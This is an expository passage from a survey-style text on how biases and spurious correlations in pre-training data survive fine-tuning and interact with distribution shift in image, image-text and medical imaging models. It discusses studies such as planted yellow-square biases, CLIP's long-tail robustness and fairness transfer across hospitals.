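Web images show some kinds of objects far more often than others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied how this imbalance affects a model. They counted how often ImageNet's classes appeared in several image-text datasets and found that largely the same classes were common or rare in all of them.

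They then compared each class's frequency in the training data with a model's accuracy on the class and with how often the model predicted it. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. CLIP's accuracy depended less on class frequency than an ordinary classifier's did, and how often CLIP predicted a class was only weakly related to the class's frequency.

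Part of the reason is the way CLIP trains. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes for every training image, so a rare class always competes with the most common ones. CLIP only has to find the right caption among those in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a much smaller share of the web's content. CLIP therefore often trains on a rare class without most of the common ones in the batch.

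To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier that chose among a random subset of the classes at each training step. Its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on captions that gave only the class name in a standard sentence. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

More detailed captions and more training data also weakened the link between frequency and accuracy, but using web images did not weaken it by itself. Among CLIP models trained on about 450,000 images, those trained on a sample with the web's natural imbalance were more biased than those trained on web images with the milder imbalance of ImageNet-Captions.

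CLIP's training method cannot make up for missing examples. In an experiment that cut the rare classes to one image each or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them. It did much better with a text encoder from an existing CLIP model, but that encoder had presumably learned about those classes from the captions it was trained on.

The frequency counts come from simple text matching, so captions that use a class name in another sense add noise. CLIP's accuracy still varies a lot between classes, although frequency explains little of the variation. Some ImageNet classes are harder than others, and a few, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly impossible to separate. The study covers only rare classes, so it does not show whether CLIP's training method protects against spurious features.

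### Model size and the amount of data

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public image-text models for reliance on spurious features. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights, and their 24 training datasets had between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples. All the tests were zero-shot, so training on task data could not have added or removed a bias.

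One test was to recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits, where gender is the spurious feature. The other, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures in which the model must classify a car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both be misleading. The two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object give eight groups, and the score is worst-group accuracy.

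The table gives rank correlations between properties of the models and their scores. The number of patches is how many pieces a model divides an image into, which depends on the image size and the patch size.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
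| Number of patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly better at UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.0% and 83.1%, scored 31.2% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars groups. Model size correlated with accuracy on pictures where the background and the second object both matched the car (0.52), but much less where both conflicted with it (0.16). The amount of training data correlated about equally with accuracy on both kinds of picture (0.53 and 0.54).

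Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed in size but had the same training data, patch size and image resolution. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, a drop they attribute to scaling. But individual differences ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, so an average this small is hard to distinguish from zero. The results support the claim that larger models are not reliably less biased, but they don't show that larger models are more biased.

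The benefit of more data also has limits. Among models trained on CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web data in several sizes, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million examples to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with about a billion. It was 60.8% with 12.8 billion, so in this collection the benefit seems to have stopped at around a billion.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute a gain of up to 25 points to careful selection of the training data. In their comparison, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The two averages cover different kinds of model, so selection may not be the only cause. CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset from the same source, allow a closer comparison. Models trained on each averaged 62.0%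 on UrbanCars, although filtering went with a gain on CelebA from 52.7% to 81.1%.

Low worst-group accuracy can come from the prompts rather than a spurious feature. UrbanCars has only two answers, so a model whose prompts favour "country" will do badly on urban cars whatever the background. A different set of prompts raised the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score somewhat, from 0.05 to 0.19.

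### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning removes a bias is to introduce one deliberately beforehand. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) begins with a linear model, in which training on the task data never changes the weights for features that the data lack, so it preserves harmful associations as well as useful knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used the same property to explain the benefits of pre-training.

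In the earlier example with two features, suppose that x₂ is 1 if an image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise, and that pre-training has set its weight w₂ to 3. The task data contain no squares, so fine-tuning leaves w₂ at 3 while setting w₁ to 2. A negative example with x₁ = −1 and a yellow square then has a score of −2 + 3 = 1, so the model gives the wrong, positive label a probability of 0.73. Without the square, that probability would be 0.12.

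To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, which has 118 classes of dog. They left the labels unchanged, so the square became a spurious feature that predicted "dog". They pre-trained one ResNet-18 on this altered dataset and another on the original. They then adapted both to other image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and collections of birds, cars, food and flowers. The training images in these datasets had no yellow squares.

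Their test was to add the square to the new test images and measure

P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

where C is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and T(x) the same image with the square. This is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once the square is there. If a model classifies 900 images correctly and the square makes it misclassify 180 of them, the rate is 20%. A square can also cause mistakes by hiding part of an object, which is why the comparison with the network pre-trained on unaltered images is necessary.

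Salman and colleagues used both linear probing and full fine-tuning. They also tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares evenly across the classes in the task data, so that a square no longer predicted the class.

| Task data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | The bias survived on all the datasets | The bias survived, but more weakly |
| Yellow squares spread evenly across classes | Some of the bias survived | The bias disappeared |

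Linear probing does not change the features that respond to the square. Full fine-tuning can change them, but is unlikely to unless squares appear in the task data.

Putting squares on more of the dog pictures made the original ImageNet model more sensitive to them. After adaptation, however, sensitivity wasn't clearly related to how common the squares had been, and the bias persisted even when only a small fraction of the pre-training images had squares. A developer therefore can't assume that a rare flaw in the pre-training data is harmless.

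How much of the bias survives full fine-tuning depends on the network's architecture. Salman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other standard architectures. The bias survived linear probing in all of them, but less of it survived full fine-tuning than in ResNet-18, the architecture used in the main experiments.

### Biases that nobody planted

Salman and colleagues also tested biases more realistic than yellow squares. In one experiment, they pre-trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which people often appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal with no people in them. Under both linear probing and full fine-tuning, the presence of people still strongly affected the model's predictions.

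In another experiment, researchers pre-trained a network on CelebA portraits to tell old faces from young ones. The data had 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women, so gender was a spurious feature for age. A comparison network trained on 2,500 faces from each group. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on 10,000 other portraits, again 2,500 from each group. Even after full fine-tuning, the network with biased pre-training remained more sensitive to gender than the comparison network.

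This result is harder to explain than the yellow square. The square was absent from the task data, but here the task data included plenty of old women and young men, and gender did not predict age. The argument about linear models doesn't apply, because these examples gave training a signal that could have corrected the bias.

The last group of experiments used a model trained on ImageNet with no deliberate changes to the data. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences, tennis balls and cowboy hats. Salman and colleagues first confirmed that adding a fence pattern, a yellow circle or a hat to any picture made the model more likely to predict the corresponding class. They then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, which has none of these classes, and added the same features to its test images.

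The adapted models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. The predictions of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 barely changed, which suggests that the cause was pre-training rather than damage to the pictures. The fence and the tennis ball had similar effects after adaptation to several other datasets, including images of birds and of indoor and outdoor scenes. These additions are artificial, and a fence pattern across a whole image is much more prominent than most fences in real photographs. The experiments show that ordinary pre-training can leave such biases in a model, but they don't measure how often the biases cause mistakes in use.

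### Correcting an inherited bias with task data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but were more optimistic about removing these biases. They used full fine-tuning throughout and studied both spurious correlations and under-representation.

To study spurious correlations, the researchers pre-trained one ResNet-50 to classify people in CelebA as men or women, which forced it to learn gender-related features. They pre-trained three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead, then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or blond hair.

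The measure of bias was the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the model labels as having it. The difference between the rates for women and men shows which group the model mislabels in this way more often. Pre-training on gender made this difference larger than in any of the comparison networks for only 4 of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

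The fine-tuned model was more likely to inherit bias when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the task data and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. The number of fine-tuning images also mattered. The choice of pre-trained network stopped making a difference at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. But on a version of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which objects strongly predicted gender, the difference between the pre-trained networks grew when the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the shortcut was so useful on this task that training kept reinforcing it.

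Researchers tried to correct bias from pre-training by changing the proportions of the fine-tuning data but not of the test data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels, to recognise eyebags. Women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in the test data.

| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | False positive rate, women minus men |
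|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

When the women's share was 20%, the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share to 30% removed about two fifths of this difference with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% removed nearly all of it but reduced performance slightly. These changes required new images. Reweighting existing images had a similar but weaker effect, and weights equivalent to a 30% share reduced the difference from 45 to 34 percentage points.

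Similar changes worked for recognising chairs in COCO. A network pre-trained on scenes had an area under the curve of 0.84 and a difference of −0.024. Raising the share of women in the pictures with chairs from 20% to 40% shrank the difference to −0.002 without changing the area under the curve.

These corrections reduce a model's total bias, not only the part inherited from pre-training. Men made up 80% of the people with eyebags in the original task data, so even a network with unbiased pre-training could learn to associate eyebags with men. The experiments show that better task data can offset bias, but not how much of that bias came from pre-training and how much from the original task data.

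### Groups missing from pre-training

To study under-representation in pre-training, Wang and Russakovsky divided a class into two varieties, such as blond and brown hair within the class of light hair. They pre-trained one network to recognise only the first variety and another to recognise only the second, then fine-tuned both to recognise the whole class. They measured bias as how much worse the first network did on the second variety than the second network did.

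When the positive examples were split equally between the two varieties, the difference in the area under the ROC curve over 12 such pairs averaged 0.124 after fine-tuning on 128 images and 0.036 after fine-tuning on 1,024. More task data therefore removed most, but not all, of the disadvantage.

They then started with fine-tuning data in which only 10% of the positive examples were of the variety that the first network had not seen. Raising this share to 30% was enough for the first network to match the other in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of the 12 with 1,024.

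A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Many pre-training datasets mostly show objects from richer countries, and the same object can look different elsewhere. For example, soap may come as a bar or in a pump bottle. The researchers fine-tuned two networks on 128 images of 15 kinds of object, with 90% of the images from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street. They counted an answer as correct if the right object was among the network's five most likely labels.

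A network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4% on Dollar Street, and one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection, scored 13.1%. Raising the share of Dollar Street images from 10% to 20%, or from about 13 images to about 26, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than switching to GeoDE.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Five random guesses among 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time, so the model presumably chose from a longer list of labels. Also, only the ImageNet network received the extra images. The GeoDE network might have improved with them too, so the result does not mean that the pre-training data stopped mattering.

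### How far the two studies disagree

Salman and colleagues emphasise that bias can survive careful preparation of the task data, while Wang and Russakovsky emphasise that modest changes to the task data can correct it. Wang and Russakovsky think the findings differ probably because Salman and colleagues froze layers. The yellow square results fit this explanation, since when squares appeared evenly across the classes of the task data, some of the bias survived linear probing but none survived full fine-tuning.

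The explanation does not fit the age experiment, where a gender bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. A shortage of data does not explain that result either, since the 10,000 portraits were more than twice the number at which the choice of pre-trained network stopped mattering for eyebags. The similarity between the pre-training task and the later one may matter more. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to judge age in a biased way, so it could do the new task with little change, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to classify gender and had to learn a new attribute. Neither study tested this possibility.

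The advice in Wang and Russakovsky's paper and in Salman and colleagues' paper is also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Wang and Russakovsky write that developers may sometimes need to over-correct by using task data that lean the opposite way from the bias. Salman and colleagues balanced their portraits but did not try a set in which old women and young men were the majority. Such a set might have removed the bias that remained after balancing.

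More seriously, developers can correct a bias through task data only if they know about it. Wang and Russakovsky's corrections require labels for gender, or for the variety of object in each picture. Somebody who downloads a pre-trained model with a hidden response to yellow squares has no reason to put yellow squares in the task data, and ordinary test images would not reveal the problem.

### Image-text and language models

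Developers often build chatbots that can process images by connecting a CLIP model to a language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether social bias in CLIP carries over to such systems. They chose ten CLIP models with similar overall accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, using the same data each time.

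Ramos and colleagues then measured how biased the systems were when they described pictures and answered questions about them, and calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after this training. Most were weak, the strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. For instance, when a CLIP model did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people, the system built from it did not consistently do better on them.

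They suggest that training makes the different CLIP models fit the same language model, so their differences largely disappear. The average pairwise similarity between the systems' representations of the same images rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it may seem. With only ten models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compares models with one another, so a bias that all ten shared would produce no correlation even if it carried over completely. Ramos and colleagues show that the ranking of the CLIP models by bias is a poor guide to the ranking of the finished systems, which may still have CLIP's biases.

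Results for language models mostly suggest that bias from pre-training survives fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares gender bias in pre-trained language models with bias in their answers to prompts, and finds strong correlations, of at least 0.97 when the models reason step by step. This is not surprising, since prompting changes no weights, but the study also finds that instruction fine-tuning, which does change them, has little effect on the models' biases.

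*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning on about 30 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, on each other's instruction data and compared the patterns of bias. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

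These findings are consistent with the image experiments. Wang and Russakovsky corrected biases with task data chosen to counteract them, whereas general instruction data are rarely chosen to counteract a particular bias.

### Text in the corner of chest X-rays

Even if a feature survives fine-tuning, the model may not use it for its predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied the letters and codes that hospitals print on chest X-rays. This text can be a spurious feature because it may reveal where the X-ray was taken, and some hospitals see more cases of a disease than others.

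Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined a vision transformer pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection. It has 144 attention heads, components that control how much information the network takes from each part of an image. In 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, one head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those images and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to the text printed in the corner.

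They then fine-tuned the whole network on the 200 X-rays, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images (98.4%). When they fine-tuned only the last two layers and the classifier, it did so in 122. These figures describe where one head directs its attention, not how many X-rays the model classified from the text.

The effect on predictions was much less clear. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a similar transformer that somebody else had fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three suspicious heads, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively. If the model had depended on these heads to read the text, the diagnosis should have changed clearly more often in the first group.

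Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing a few heads makes no difference because other parts of the network carry the same information. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a model that doesn't use the text to make a diagnosis. A more direct test would be to paint over the text and count how many diagnoses change.

The study also does not isolate inheritance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi write that the printed text was correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so training did not favour suppressing the head and might even have strengthened it. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the task data either lacked the spurious feature or gave it no predictive value. Fine-tuning the X-ray network also used only 200 images and small training steps, which would leave many of its features intact whether or not they were useful.

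Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose fine-tuning on two sets of X-rays of equal size, one with the text and one without. Adding a network trained from scratch would help show how much of the behaviour comes from pre-training and how much from the X-rays.

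## Why distribution shift makes pre-training bias worse

A fine-tuned model can keep a bias from pre-training that causes no extra mistakes on data like its task data, so the bias may matter only when the data change. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) described this risk early in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report on models pre-trained on broad data. They argued that pre-training affects how a model treats inputs unlike its task data, which often helps under distribution shift but can also carry over associations that do harm when the data shift. They reported no experiment testing this. They also wrote that pre-training may strengthen or weaken the effect of a spurious correlation, depending on the task and its relation to the pre-training data.

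### Four error rates

Bias and shift can both raise a model's error rate without making each other worse. They compound only if together they cost more than the sum of their separate costs. Checking this takes two models that differ only in whether their pre-training data had the flaw, each tested on both reference and shifted data. Here are some invented error rates:

| Pre-training | Reference data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
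|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 | 20 |
| Biased | 8 | 32 |

The bias alone costs 3 points and the shift alone costs 15. If the costs simply added up, the biased model would get 5 + 3 + 15 = 23% of the shifted data wrong. It gets 32% wrong, so there is an interaction of 9 points. In general, if E is the error rate,

interaction = [E(biased, shifted) − E(unbiased, shifted)] − [E(biased, reference) − E(unbiased, reference)]

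and bias and shift compound when this is positive.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether we compare differences or ratios. In the table, the bias multiplies the error rate by 1.6 on both kinds of data, so there is an interaction in the differences but not in the ratios. Differences are more useful for estimating how many extra mistakes a bias will cause, but an interaction that appears on only one scale is weaker evidence that the shift changed how the bias works. If the bias has no effect or helps on reference data but does harm on shifted data, the interaction is positive on both scales.

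### Features missing from the task data

Fine-tuning can correct a bias only if the task data contain relevant examples. In the two-feature example illustrating Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, x₂ was always 0 in the task data, so fine-tuning changed w₁ to about 2 but left w₂ at its pre-trained value.

Now suppose x₂ went with negative labels in the pre-training data, so w₂ starts at −3. This changes nothing on the task data. But the new input (1, 1), whose true label is positive, now scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the probability of the correct label falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

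For an input (1, s), the score is 2 − 3s, so the prediction flips once s exceeds about 2/3:

| s | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 |

On a test with a faint version of the feature, the model would therefore be less confident but just as accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

Suppose that x₂ is 1 for every input in use, that the two labels are equally common, and that the sign of x₁ still matches the label in 88% of cases. The model with w₂ = 0 gets 12% wrong, as before. The biased model gives every input a negative score, either −1 or −5, so it gets half of them wrong. Neither the bias nor the shift raises the error rate alone, but together they raise it by 38 percentage points.

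Deep networks are less predictable, but Salman and colleagues' yellow-square bias followed a similar pattern. It survived when the task data had no squares and disappeared after full fine-tuning on data with squares in every class. Bommasani and colleagues give a more natural example. CLIP learned to respond to written words in images, and it classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. They warn that a face recognition system built on CLIP would still be sensitive to text, so someone might evade it by wearing clothes with words on them. Ordinary photographs of faces probably contain too little text for fine-tuning to correct this.

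### Weaker evidence about the object

A shift can also make a bias more harmful by weakening the features that define the label. In fog, for example, a bird's shape is harder to see, so a model that also responds to the background may depend more on the background.

Suppose a model has to separate waterbirds from landbirds and turns what it sees of the bird into a number. For waterbirds this number follows a normal distribution with mean k and standard deviation 1, and for landbirds the mean is −k. An unbiased model answers by the sign of the number. A biased model first adds 1 if the background is water and subtracts 1 if it is land. Half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the background is no help. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the error rates are

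unbiased: Φ(−k)

biased: ½Φ(−k − 1) + ½Φ(−k + 1)

| Strength of the evidence about the bird, k | Unbiased model's error (%) | Biased model's error (%) | Difference (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 26.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

In clear photographs, where k = 3, the bias lowers accuracy by only 1 point, so removing it during fine-tuning would help little. In photographs where k = 1, it lowers accuracy by 10 points. But if the fog hides the birds completely, both models perform at chance and the bias does not affect accuracy. A more severe shift therefore does not always make a bias more harmful.

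In this example, the effect of the shift also depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The biased model makes over eight times as many mistakes as the unbiased one when k = 3, but only about 1.6 times as many when k = 1, so the shift makes the bias less important when measured as a ratio.

Something like this may have happened in LAION-C, where Li and colleagues suspected that models identified objects from the small bits of background still visible when stickers covered most of the picture. They did not compare models with different pre-training biases, so their results cannot show whether pre-training was responsible.

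### More examples of a neglected group

A model may also meet more people or objects from a group that was scarce in its pre-training data. Suppose its error rate is 4% on a well-represented group and 40% on a neglected one. If the neglected group makes up 5% of the reference data, the overall error is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%

If it makes up 40% of the data in use, the overall error is

0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 40% = 18.4%

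Compared with an unbiased model that gets 4% wrong in both groups, the biased model's overall error is 1.8 percentage points higher before the shift and 14.4 points higher after it. This meets the definition of compounding for overall error. But the error rate within each group doesn't change, and worst-group error stays at 40%, so the shift exposes a weakness the model already had.

This is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than a change in the model's answers for a given group. It is also easier to anticipate, because a developer who knows each group's error rate and the new proportions can calculate the 18.4% in advance. A test on the reference data could not reveal the effect of a feature that those data lack.

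The calculation also assumes that pre-training caused the 40% error rate. If the neglected group is inherently harder to classify, an unbiased model would also do badly on it, and the same rise in overall error would not be evidence of pre-training bias.

### Experiments that vary both pre-training and shift

*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) gives a formal name to harm that a model inherits from pre-training:

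CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

Here f is the pre-trained model, which depends on the pre-training data D_up, the architecture M and the pre-training method A_up. The harm, g, also depends on the downstream data D_down and the adaptation method A_down. This definition makes harm a function of both datasets, but it would also hold if their effects only added together, so experiments are needed to show whether they compound.

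Few experiments measure all four error rates. Salman and colleagues' yellow-square experiments do, by testing networks with and without the planted bias on images with and without the square. The LAION-Natural experiment does the same for a missing domain. Leaving renditions out of pre-training lowered CLIP's accuracy on renditions by 23 points but slightly raised it on natural images, an interaction of about 24 points. The experiment tested the models zero-shot, so it does not show how much of this interaction would remain after fine-tuning.

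In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of ImageNet in which between 0% and 30% of the training images had a random wrong label, then pre-trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They also pre-trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M after swapping captions between some of the images. They adapted all the models by linear probing.

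On 14 datasets without a shift, pre-training with 5% or 10% wrong labels gave slightly better average accuracy than pre-training with the original labels. On shifted data, such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs, even 5% wrong labels reduced accuracy. The same reversal appeared within the tasks used to test shift, so the evidence does not rest only on the weaker comparison between different datasets. In those tasks, the 5% models did better on held-out images from the training source and worse on images from other sources. Because the noise raised accuracy without a shift and lowered it with one, the interaction between noise and shift does not depend on the scale used to measure accuracy.

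*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), a longer version of the study, added a vision transformer and other ways of adapting the models. The effects of the noise were largest with linear probing, smaller with LoRA (which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights fixed), and smallest with full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the gap was no longer prominent in the ResNet-50 but was still significant in the larger transformer. This fits the idea that task data can correct more of a flaw when training can change more of the network.

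Chen and colleagues suggest that noise harms generalisation by spreading the features over more directions. They put the features of all the images in a matrix and calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their measure is

−log(σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_D))

where σ₁ is the largest of the D values. Singular values of 6, 2 and 2 give 0.51, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.92, because no direction dominates as much. More noise raised this measure, and higher values went with lower accuracy on shifted data. That is only a correlation, so the spread may be a side effect of the noise and not the cause of the lower accuracy.

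The study is good evidence that a flaw in pre-training data can be harmless until the distribution shifts. But random wrong labels differ from the biases discussed here because they don't tie a label to a background, a group or a domain, so the study doesn't show that a natural spurious correlation would behave the same way.

### A benchmark of physics models

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models under different combinations of training-data balance and shift direction. Each model receives five frames of a simulated physical system, such as a wave or a chemical reaction, and predicts the next ten. The benchmark covers eight kinds of system and five model designs. Each design was trained from scratch and also fine-tuned from pre-trained models of three sizes.

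The test conditions combined five levels of change between frames with five levels of complexity in the system's starting state. The training data covered only three of these 25 combinations: small changes with simple starts, medium changes with medium starts, and large changes with complex starts. The researchers made three training mixtures of equal size, one mostly simple, one balanced and one mostly complex.

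The error in the table is the size of the difference between the predicted and true states, divided by the size of the true state. The last two columns divide each model's error by its own error on the three familiar combinations, then average the results.

| Test conditions | Error, mostly simple | Error, balanced | Error, mostly complex | Error ratio, mostly simple | Error ratio, mostly complex |
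|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Unfamiliar amount of change | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Unfamiliar starting state | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

Training on mostly simple data instead of mostly complex data increased the error by 0.016 on familiar combinations and by 0.012 when the amount of change was unfamiliar. The two increases are similar, so these averages are not evidence that distribution shift worsens the effect of a poor training mixture.

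Relative to its starting point, however, the mostly complex mixture's error increases more. Chu and colleagues conclude that its gains on familiar conditions carry over unevenly. But its error was lower than the mostly simple mixture's in every row, and its ratio is higher partly because it started from a lower error. A few very easy systems also strongly affect the average ratio, which is 4.33 even though the overall errors of 0.240 and 0.436 differ by a factor of only 1.8.

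Averages over all shifts also hide that the effect of unbalanced training data on error depends on whether the shift is towards conditions underrepresented in the data. Compared with the balanced mixture, the mostly complex mixture had 9.5% lower error on large changes with complex starts, and 5.8% lower error on even larger, unfamiliar changes with complex starts. Its error was 7.6% higher on small changes with simple starts, and 8.0% higher on small changes with even simpler, unfamiliar starts.

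But the mixtures were task data, so these results are about bias in fine-tuning. The researchers varied pre-training only by including it or leaving it out. For medium-sized models, pre-training raised the error in 15 of 40 combinations of design and physical system. In one design, Poseidon, pre-training nearly tripled the error on one system and cut it by 38% on another. Chu and colleagues suggest that pre-training biases the models toward particular kinds of physics. This is plausible, but testing it would require pre-training the same design once on balanced data and once on unbalanced data.

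### Fairness after a change of hospital

Medical studies show more clearly that a shift can affect one group more than another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

They measured fairness by how much groups differed in the rate of the error most likely to leave a patient untreated. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, this is the share of collapsed lungs it misses. For a model that classifies X-rays as normal or abnormal, it is the share of ill patients it labels healthy.

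Models that performed well in Boston usually performed well elsewhere too, but fairness was less consistent. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for age in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for combined sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, five had negative correlations and three had only weakly positive ones.

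Yang and colleagues also split the new gap into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error)

The part in brackets has the same form as the interaction defined above, but compares two groups of patients instead of two kinds of pre-training. In one example, a network trained in California misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women. It had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so nearly all of the gap in Boston came from the shift's unequal effect.

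Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found a larger change in a model that predicts skin conditions. They trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among its top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American cases similar to the training data and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia.

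They also set out conditions under which fairness must carry over. For example, among patients with the same diagnosis, the differences in error rates between groups stay the same if each group's images have the same distribution in both places. In Colombia, the images differed even after the researchers accounted for diagnosis, age and sex. Patients' ages and the frequency of some conditions also differed, so no single correction would have dealt with the whole shift.

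The same condition probably fails for many chest X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a standard network could identify which dataset an X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy, probably because of differences in scanners, procedures or marks on the images. Performance was also worse for under-represented groups of patients.

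None of this shows that pre-training bias caused the gaps. Yang and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights, and Schrouff and colleagues did not vary pre-training either. The gaps could come entirely from the task data or from real differences between patients. A direct test would repeat one of these studies with two pre-trained models, one of them trained on far fewer examples of some group.

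Such gaps are also hard to predict from how much a model's features reveal about patients' demographics. Yang and colleagues found that networks whose features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger fairness gaps in Boston. Networks chosen because their features revealed the least were fairer elsewhere than networks chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. But *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a frozen pre-trained network. Its early layers contained the least information about race, yet classifiers built on them had the largest gaps between groups.

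Improvements in fairness can also hold when a model is used at a different hospital. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) combined XGBoost retraining, which uses decision trees, with active learning, which selects the most useful new examples to label. This combination reduced bias across sex, age and race more than the other methods tested, both on data like the training data and on data from another source.

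### Shifts and pre-training that reduce the harm

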